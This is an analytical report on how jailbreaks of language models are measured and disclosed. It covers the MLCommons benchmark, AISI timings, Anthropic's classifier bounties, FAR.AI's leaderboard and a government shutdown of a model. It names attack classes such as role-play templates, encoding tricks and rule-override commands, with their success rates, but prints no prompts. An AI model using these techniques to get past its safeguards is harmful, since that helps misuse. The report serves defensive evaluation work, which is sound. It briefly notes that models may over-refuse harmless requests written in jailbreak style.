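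The gap between a model's rates of unsafe answers with and without a jailbreak is more informative than the attack success rate alone, because some models give unsafe answers without any attack. If a model's attack success rate is 19% but it answers 18% of the same requests unsafely when asked plainly, the jailbreaks have added only one percentage point. In the pooled results, this gap varied widely from hazard to hazard.

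| Hazard | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe, attacked prompts | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The gaps were largest for the hazards where models most reliably refuse plain requests. Maple and colleagues explain that an attack has the most refusal behaviour to overcome in these hazards. This is plausible, but the figures for plain prompts rest on few cases. Each hazard had 192 answers to plain prompts (24 seeds across eight models), so the 1.56% unsafe rate for violent crimes represents three answers.

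The rate of unsafe answers also varied by type of attack. It was 35.7% for techniques based on role-play and templates, and 32.8% for those that wrapped the request in a structured format. For four other categories, including encoding tricks and direct commands to ignore the rules, it was between 12.0% and 14.9%, only slightly above the 11.08% for plain prompts. Defenders can use these rates to decide which classes of attack to work on first.

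An earlier version of the benchmark, released in October 2025, found an average gap of 19.81 points across 39 models. MLCommons changed the models, seeds, attacks and judge between versions, so the fall to 7.57 in version 1.0 does not show that models have improved. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result. Since all eight models answered the same seeds, the average for the five larger ones must have been about zero.

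Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to decode a disguised request and replied with something harmless. The judge may also have failed to decode a disguised answer and marked it safe. Maple and colleagues cannot yet say which explanation is right.

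The explanations have different implications for a customer. A model that failed to understand the attack may become vulnerable when its developer makes it more capable. A model that has learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak may also refuse harmless requests written in the same style, and it may fail against a new style. The benchmark did not include harmless requests in jailbreak form, which would have helped to identify this behaviour. MLCommons may test for it later, but for now a negative gap is weak evidence that a model is well defended against jailbreaks.

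### Errors in the automated judge

To check the judge, the researchers had people label 859 model responses. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 and largely agreed on which were unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88. A single reviewer labelled the rest. The judge passed 16.4% of the responses labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe. MLCommons had reported rates of 17.1% and 29.7% for the earlier version. The researchers tuned the new judge to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to produce more false alarms.

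These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole, so readers cannot use them to correct the published results. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of all safe answers, it would have reported an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even if every response had been safe. It reported 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

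How much this matters for the Resilience Gap depends on whether the errors are the same in both conditions. Suppose the judge misses a share *a* of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share *b* of safe ones, with and without attacks. Then

measured gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true gap

and the benchmark understates the damage. But if the judge raises more false alarms on attacked answers, part of the gap comes from the judge. That is a real possibility, because Maple and colleagues found such answers harder to assess for people as well as machines. They warn readers not to treat the unsafe rates as precise. They still defend the overall grades, which compare each model with a fixed reference model, since an error common to all models partly cancels out. It does not cancel if the judge is worse at reading one model's style than another's.

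Someone with access to the benchmark's responses could settle much of this by labelling a fresh sample of them, but MLCommons withholds both the responses and the prompts from the public.

### What MLCommons published and why

MLCommons divided its material as follows.

| Material | Public | Vetted reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall results | Each model's grade and Resilience Gap | The same, with the records behind them |
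| Results by hazard and by type of attack | Averages across the eight models | Each model's records |
| Attacks | Broad categories of technique | The specific techniques, rewritten prompts and code |
| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | Its component models, instructions and thresholds |
| Responses and human labels | Nothing | Full records |

The vetted reviewers are "authorized auditors and researchers" who work under controlled conditions. So far, one of MLCommons' member organisations has reviewed the attack code. The review gives some assurance that the attacks are what MLCommons says they are, but the reviewer belongs to MLCommons, and reviewing the code does not confirm the scores.

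MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice of the results, much less than the 45 to 90 days usual in software. A longer wait would have protected few users because the attacks were already known techniques and the models had open weights. Developers could block publication only if a licence prohibited benchmarking, and none of the eight licences did.

The policy differs most from software practice in how it treats vendors. Maple and colleagues would give developers a description of the general failure instead of a proof of concept, and would withhold the test prompts. This protects later scores but makes repairs somewhat harder. Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition instead gave developers the attacks on their own models. A benchmark could share attacks and still protect its scores by writing extra attacks of the same kind for developers and never using them for scoring.

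When deciding what to make public, the researchers treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow, even if the typical harm would be slight. For each hazard, they considered how severe and widespread that harm would be, whether it could be undone, whether the content has any lawful use, and how sophisticated the likely offenders are.

They also considered whether attackers lack information. Someone who has the materials for a weapon but not the knowledge gains a great deal from a model that explains how to make it, while an unsafe answer is less help to someone whose main obstacle is getting the materials. They judged disclosure to be high-risk for indiscriminate weapons because specialised knowledge is a barrier and the consequences could be catastrophic. MLCommons does not expect ever to publish anything more detailed for that category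 than an average across models.

The researchers scrutinised child sexual exploitation equally closely, because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, but reached a different decision. Child-safety experts advised them that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish those results in future. Besides severity, the researchers considered who would act on the figures, much as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend.

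The same reasoning could support publishing more about weapons. Governments and companies that host models could also use results for each model, which other testers already publish. Gray Swan keeps the test items for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private but publishes the rate at which attackers get help with chemical and biological weapons from each of 54 models. The rates per attempt were 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI also named the models it tested and gave the cost of breaking their safeguards.

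Astra and Neon are closed models, which their developers can improve. MLCommons tested only open-weight models, so attackers could use a published ranking to find the weakest one for as long as copies exist. That is a reasonable argument for more caution, but anyone can download several models and try them, so the ranking would save a determined attacker only some work. It would be more useful to someone who cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one and wants to know which model passed an expert's test.

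### Why 24 prompts are too few

MLCommons had a different reason for withholding results by model for the other hazards. One of its members had suggested publishing such sensitive figures only with margins of error, and the researchers made that a condition, which version 1.0 could not meet.

The usual 95% margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 24 prompts and a rate of 19%, close to the benchmark's average under attack, the margin is roughly 16 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 35%. Two models with the same true rate might score 10% and 28% on the same hazard by luck alone, and journalists could report that the second is nearly three times as dangerous.

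Each model gave more than 24 answers per hazard. If the researchers put every seed through all eleven attacks, each model gave 264 attacked answers per hazard, but these were responses to variations on only 24 requests. A model that readily discusses one crime may do so under most of the attacks, so the eleventh version adds little to the first ten. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *m* at 11 and *ρ* at 0.3, the 264 answers are equivalent to 66 independent ones, and the margin is a little over 9 points, compared with about 5 for 264 independent prompts.

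MLCommons could publish an estimate of *ρ* without revealing any prompts, and readers could then calculate the margins of error themselves. The estimate would be useful even for the results already released. Pooling eight models gives more answers for each hazard, but they still concern the same 24 requests, so the published averages by hazard are also less certain than the number of answers suggests. The overall grades are more certain because they draw on all 264 seeds, but sampling error of a few points could still account for a small negative gap, or for GPT-OSS 120B's positive gap of 3.3 points.

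Reducing the margin of error to 5 points for each model and hazard would take nearly 240 independent prompts per hazard, counting only the seeds, which is ten times as many as now. MLCommons has enough material, since the public and private sets for its ordinary safety benchmark together hold more than 24,000 prompts. It plans to draw seeds for the next version of the jailbreak benchmark from the private set.

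More prompts would not correct the judge's errors. The judge returns only "violating" or "non-violating", with no indication of confidence, so any margin of error Maple and colleagues gave now would reflect sampling alone. It would also not cover changes in a model's responses over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of 542 biology prompts in which the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days. One Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57% in early November.

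Withholding results until they have margins of error is a good rule, even for harmless subjects, and the reason for it has nothing to do with attackers. Figures this uncertain could harm one developer's reputation and make another look better than it is, and outsiders could not correct them because they have neither the prompts nor the responses.

### The case for open prompts

Many researchers prefer to publish everything. JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark, publishes its attack prompts, and according to Maple and colleagues, its creators require submissions to be released openly. Other researchers can then run the same prompts and check whether they get the same success rate.

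Critics have long objected to results published without prompts. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) objected that the wider research community could not corroborate outside testers' findings from pre-release tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. AISI had also reported results for five models without naming them. The newsletter AI Evaluation Digest argued in its *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* that the field needs evaluation data released in as much detail as possible, down to individual test items.

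MLCommons' own work provides an argument for openness. When its researchers tried published attacks, they sometimes could not reproduce the reported success rates. Some papers had counted any answer that was not an explicit refusal as a success, while others had counted only answers that fulfilled the harmful request. Newer models may also resist attacks that worked on older ones. The researchers could discover the discrepancies only because other people had published their methods, and nobody outside MLCommons can check its benchmark in the same way because the prompts are withheld.

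They also found a mistake in their test. One attack used a Qwen model to write its prompts, and the same model was among the eight tested, which may have made that model look weaker than it is. They reported the overlap and calculated that it would not change the model's grade. They deserve credit for that, but readers depended on their candour because the list of attacks is secret.

Against this, Maple and colleagues again warn that developers could train on the test, and add that they could also tune their models against an open judge. They cite BenchRisk, a study of how benchmarks fail, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. This is not an independent endorsement, because several people worked on both projects, but any exam has the same problem when its questions leak. Testers still use public material. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis,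 introduced a safety index on December 1 that combines four public evaluations with an adversarial one that the company developed itself.

The risk that models would be trained on the test seems a stronger reason to withhold the prompts than the risk of misuse. MLCommons did not invent any of the attacks, and a capable attacker can find all or most of them in the literature. Releasing its files would add a collection of working prompts, with each technique already set to its most successful configuration. That would help unskilled attackers, particularly against models that nobody can patch, but it would be less dangerous than releasing a new universal jailbreak.

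If MLCommons published each set of prompts when it replaced them, researchers could check the old scores without giving developers an advantage on the new test. But retired prompts would still work on old open-weight models, so people could misuse them. MLCommons might be able to release some prompts for attacks and hazards where the worst outcome is mild, such as defamation. For weapons, and wherever a cryptographic proof can't replace inspection, checking the results requires people whom both the researchers and the public trust to see the evidence.

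### Managed access in the Paraphrase Project

The Paraphrase Project, led by Microsoft, built a more complete system of managed access for a problem in biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen requests for dangerous sequences. The project found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that this software missed them.

The team presented its early work at a workshop in October 2023. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them that they probably should not distribute the paper, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, writes in *When AI Meets Biology* that the team then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers on methods of testing the software and on patches for it, and delayed publication until the patches were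 widely in use. The paper, by Wittmann and co-authors, appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the project began.

Up to that point the case resembles coordinated disclosure of a software flaw. But the team withheld the sensitive data and code even after the patches were in place. It had consulted government agencies and biosecurity bodies. Some wanted full transparency so that the work could be reproduced and extended, while others urged restraint. As a compromise, the team published the paper and entrusted the data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

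A researcher who wants the withheld material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The material is sorted into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. The rules provide for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment funds the system indefinitely. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Horvitz believes it was the first leading journal to do so.

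In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues used this arrangement again in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, withholding their supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directing requests to IBBIS.

MLCommons offers a sceptical outsider much less than the Paraphrase Project does. MLCommons holds its own evidence and decides who counts as a trusted researcher, whereas applicants to the Paraphrase Project go to IBBIS, a separate organisation with a stated procedure. IBBIS is not wholly independent, since the project's team gave it the endowment and the follow-up paper lists it among the authors' institutions. But the endowment is permanent, so IBBIS at least does not need to please the researchers to keep the system running. A jailbreak benchmark could copy the project's committee, tiers and rule for eventual release.

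The timing would be harder to copy. Only a limited number of companies screen DNA orders, so the team could wait until they had installed a patch. MLCommons has no such point to wait for, because nobody can update every copy of an open-weight model. Its prompts would also go out of date faster than biological data, so a committee that takes weeks to answer a request might be less useful.

### ADVERSA: withheld prompts and no notice to vendors

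Most researchers cannot afford endowments or expert committees. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes a test that one independent researcher ran in 65 minutes. An attacking model tried to get Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to perform five harmful tasks, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each combination of model and task. Four of the 15 conversations (26.7%) ended in a jailbreak.

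Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts and the descriptions of two of the five tasks. Researchers can ask him for the prompts, and he decides who receives them. He did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, reasoning that the attacks used ways of framing a request already described in the literature and so revealed no new technical vulnerability.

This reasoning holds for the general method but not for the prompts. Three of the four jailbreaks succeeded in the first round with the highest possible score, so the vendors would have had something specific to investigate, and emailing them would have taken almost no effort. If the exact wording was dangerous enough to keep from the public, it was worth sending to the companies that could block it. Instead, a vendor has to read the paper and ask for the prompts.

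Withholding the prompts also protects less than it seems to, because the paper lists the attacking model among its released tools. Owiredu-Ashley trained that model specifically to write such prompts without refusing. Anyone who can run it can produce new ones, so the model is closer to a working exploit than to a measurement.

The published rates are very uncertain. The standard exact method gives a 95% range of about 8% to 55% for four successes in 15. The ranges for individual models are wider. Claude's two jailbreaks in five conversations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. Owiredu-Ashley says that none of the results should be taken as a stable property of any model. Yet the paper gives a rate for each named model from five conversations, whereas MLCommons decided that 24 prompts per hazard were too few to publish such rates.

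## Hours to a jailbreak: effort as the published measure

The success rates in *ADVERSA* and the Resilience Gap in the MLCommons benchmark both measure attacks that the testers already had, not how hard it would be to find a better one. For a universal jailbreak, most of the effort goes into finding the first prompt that works, because anyone who has that prompt can then reuse it.

Some testers therefore publish the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak. This gives a government a rough idea of who else could do it, which a success rate does not. Many amateurs could repeat a ten-minute jailbreak that uses a trick from the internet, but far fewer people could invent a new attack over several days. The time also suggests how long a new model's safeguards might hold. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that safeguards will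 not prevent all misuse but can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become easy to obtain and widespread, which gives society time to prepare. Customers can also use these times to compare suppliers.

### The UK institute's timings

AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, without naming them. Its red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. Both attacks obtained answers to requests about biological misuse. AISI expected a novice to need far longer to develop an attack like the second. By the time of this comparison, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

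The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. A comparison of two models cannot support that claim, because other differences produce gaps nearly as large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's work, Davies (2025) said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. He called time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

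The two timings also measure different kinds of work. In the 10-minute test, the red-teamers applied an attack that was already public, while in the seven-hour test they had to develop a new one. If somebody had posted the new attack online the day before, the seven-hour test might have taken ten minutes. A time to jailbreak therefore depends on what other people have disclosed. Testers who publish their attack along with the time make that time obsolete, unless the vendor has already blocked the attack.

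AISI's later tests produced times of the same order. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the attack worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version, and customers can't tell from it whether the updates helped.

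Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. AISI needed hours to develop a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange and days to extend it to longer tasks carried out by an agent, according to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's documentation for the model. Either figure could be reported as the time to jailbreak Fable 5, so a published time needs to define success.

### Anthropic's 1,736 hours

In January 2026, Anthropic published a result that looks much stronger. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested new safety classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. They offered rewards of up to $35,000 to outside red-teamers who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The researchers classed an attack that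 got answers to at least six questions as a high-risk vulnerability, and one that got answers to all eight as a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's 1,736 hours measure different things, so the large gap between them can't be read as Anthropic's lead. AISI reported how long a successful search took, whereas Anthropic added up the time of everyone who took part, including those who found nothing. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours, so Anthropic could accurately report either 30 hours to find it or 1,736 hours of effort per vulnerability found, nearly 60 times as much. The finder's time and skill are more relevant to a government worried about one skilled group. The total is more useful for judging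 how rare such flaws are when many people are looking.

The total is also an estimate, which Anthropic made from usage logs divided into five-minute blocks. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used a similar method to estimate 4,720 hours for its own test, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers calibrated that estimate against red-teamers' self-reported hours and warned that it might be too high. The same relative uncertainty would put the newer total between about 1,200 and 2,700 hours.

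Cunningham and colleagues prefer to compare systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, because their four test campaigns differed in size.

| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Single classifier reading both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
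| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

This is a fairer comparison than total hours, but the counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, red-teamers would have found an average of about 1.1 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the final version is stronger than the system it replaced. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is somewhat better evidence, because red-teamers would have found 3.7 on average at the old rate, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Both calculations assume equally good red-teamers and independent attempts, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns.

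Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports the hours and attempts spent on the final version and the lack of universal jailbreaks, but leaves out the experts' success against the earlier two-stage version.

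In February 2026, AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack that had beaten classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI told the two companies before publishing, and it withheld the attack strings, the code and some details of the algorithm.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

Attempts are easier to convert into probabilities than hours are. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. Anthropic's red-teamers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so they would reach 100 in less than an hour. A 1% success rate is therefore poor protection unless the vendor notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

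The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on the success rate when a search finds nothing. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. With no success in 198,000 attempts, the bound is 3/198,000, or about 1.5 in 100,000.

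If the true success rate were at the bound, an attacker would still have an even chance of success after about 46,000 attempts, or around 400 hours at the pace of the bounty. A few determined people could do that in a month or two.

Even this bound is too low, because the attempts were not independent. People averaged more than one attempt every 40 seconds, too fast to have a new idea each time, so many of the 198,000 attempts must have been small variations on others. MLCommons had the same problem with 264 answers that came from only 24 requests. If the attempts amounted to 1,000 separate ideas, the bound would be 0.3%, about 200 times higher.

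Attackers also learn from their failures, so no single value of *p* describes every attempt. Someone who has spent a week studying what a classifier blocks is more likely to succeed on the next attempt than someone who started that morning. A bounty hunter will also stop when the likely reward no longer justifies the time, while a government intelligence service might keep going for months. The 198,000 failures show that this group, with these incentives, did not find a universal jailbreak, but they are much weaker evidence that attackers with more skill or patience would fail.

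### FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks

In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same search on four leading models and reported the effort in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

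| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The first two rows show how much the tester's skill matters. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert chose from the same techniques, so one person's experience raised the success rate 12-fold on one model and 26-fold on the other. A published number of hours could mislead readers by a similar factor if they don't know who did the testing.

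The dollar figures also depend on how the researchers define cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for cyber requests to Grok 4.5, which is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also estimates what an attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, after allowing for near-duplicates among the successes. That comes to $206 if the attacker screens each candidate cheaply first, and $954 if they test every candidate in full. All three figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The order of the models stayed the same whichever method the researchers used, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the prices.

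The counts are probably too low. Timm and colleagues used automated judges, which missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people had identified in a sample of responses, and a third of those for biology. If the judges missed a third of the successes for every attack, even a biological jailbreak that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. This may be part of the reason the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. It cannot be the only reason, because the expert's combinations had produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in an older model, Grok 4.3.

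The $14,000 figure, calculated with the rule of three, is a lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak by FAR.AI's method, if one exists. It is the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it mainly reflects how much searching FAR.AI did. It does not show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally secure. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because they would have cost too much to run at this scale, although it considers them particularly effective against well-defended models.

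Both models with no finds have had universal jailbreaks or something close to them. Five days after FAR.AI launched the leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and co-wrote the leaderboard, wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. People found a way through even though OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one chip for 80 years, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, according to *GPT-5.6*, its safety document for the model. AISI had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours, though Anthropic may have changed its safeguards before FAR.AI tested it in mid-July.

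FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted report before publication and offers it on request to governments, safety institutes, other developers and established security researchers. The public version leaves out operational details but, unlike AISI's comparison, names the models. Naming them helps attackers choose a target, but it seems right because all four are closed models, which their developers can repair with defences that competitors already use. AISI may have less freedom to name models because much of its testing depends on companies' cooperation, but timings for "Model A" and "Model B" are of little use to a government department choosing a supplier.

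### Why software reports seldom give the effort

People who report software bugs seldom say how long they spent looking. The CVSS severity score accounts for how complex an attack is to carry out, but not how long the flaw took to find. The vendor needs to know where the bug is, and once customers have installed the patch, the time spent finding the bug makes no difference to them.

A vendor that blocks a reported jailbreak can still expect others to exist, so the hours spent finding that one give a rough estimate of how long the next will take. A similar estimate might be useful for large programs, which also contain many undiscovered bugs, but a software vendor can at least remove each bug it learns about and be reasonably sure it is gone.

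CNAS wants CAISI and the US National Security Agency to meet model developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead. A series of timings could inform those meetings better than a single record, if the same testers repeated the same task on each new model, with the same access and the same rule for when to stop. They would also have to report each subject separately, because a combined figure can hide an improvement in one of them. When FAR.AI compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, the expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in the successor, but the numbers in the other four domains were similar or higher.

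## The Claude Fable 5 shutdown and the scale for jailbreak severity

Hours and dollars measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, but not how much harm it can do once found. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the harm from a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and neither published the jailbreak. The dispute took the model, which had hundreds of millions of users, offline for 19 days. Anthropic then drafted a severity scale so that developers and governments could describe future jailbreaks in the same terms.

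### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong classifiers for cybersecurity requests, and Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

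Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that offers Claude through its cloud service, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The researchers' report reached the US government within days of the model's release. CNAS writes that officials also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies.

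At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation and told AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

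On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that weeks of negotiations had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reported that by then Anthropic had trained a new classifier and CAISI had reviewed the safeguards. Users got Fable 5 back on July 1.

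### The dispute over "verbal evidence"

The government said little in public about the jailbreak. According to CNAS, the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner" and issued the order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. When the government lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. None of these statements included a success rate, a list of tasks or any other measure of severity.

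Anthropic responded on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The statement said that the government's letter had not explained the national security concern in any detail, and that officials had given only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled every developer's models over such findings, essentially all new frontier model releases would halt. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

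The phrase "verbal evidence" is easy to misread, because there was also a written report. In the same statement, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed to be the basis of the directive, so it had probably read the report by that evening. Its complaint was that the government had not supplied the evidence itself. That is a fair complaint about procedure, but it has no bearing on whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

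A mathematical result published that month supports Anthropic's argument about recalls. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If every jailbreak justified a recall, no model could stay on the market. But the proof does not show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much they help an attacker, which were the points in dispute.

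Anthropic's reassurances also left out how far AISI had got in jailbreaking Fable 5. The company said on June 12, and again on June 30, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model, but AISI had jailbroken it within hours. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

At most three days passed between the release and the order, compared with the 45 days that CERT/CC allows. Anthropic, the vendor, also reversed the usual roles in coordinated disclosure by telling the public what kind of attack it was. Whether that was harmless or careless depends on whether Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new.

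### Testing the jailbreak against weaker models

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, and tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic names eight models that could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

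A comparison like this changes what a jailbreak report means. An attack success rate measures how often the safeguards failed. The comparison measures what the attacker gained from the failure:

gain = what the attacker can do with the jailbroken model − what the attacker can do with the best other tool available

A jailbreak that works every time provides no gain if an ordinary request to another model produces the same result, but one that works once in fifty attempts could be very serious if it produces something no other tool can. The Resilience Gap applies similar logic within a single model.

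Anthropic's comparison is the most useful evidence either side released, and it favours Anthropic. However, it covers only what the Amazon researchers happened to get out of the model, and they may have tried the technique on easy code. A harder test would be to use the technique on code containing flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and see whether Fable 5 then finds them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe such a test.

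The comparison also depends on the test conditions. Finding a vulnerability is easier when someone points the model to the right file than when it has to search a whole codebase, and easier with twenty attempts than with one. The published account doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts or the number of vulnerabilities. Some of the flaws were already known, so the models may have come across them in training. Amazon and the government have the report and could rerun the comparison on the same public models. Hardly anyone else could, although Resilient Cyber mentions a podcast on which Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, discussed reviewing parts of the report.

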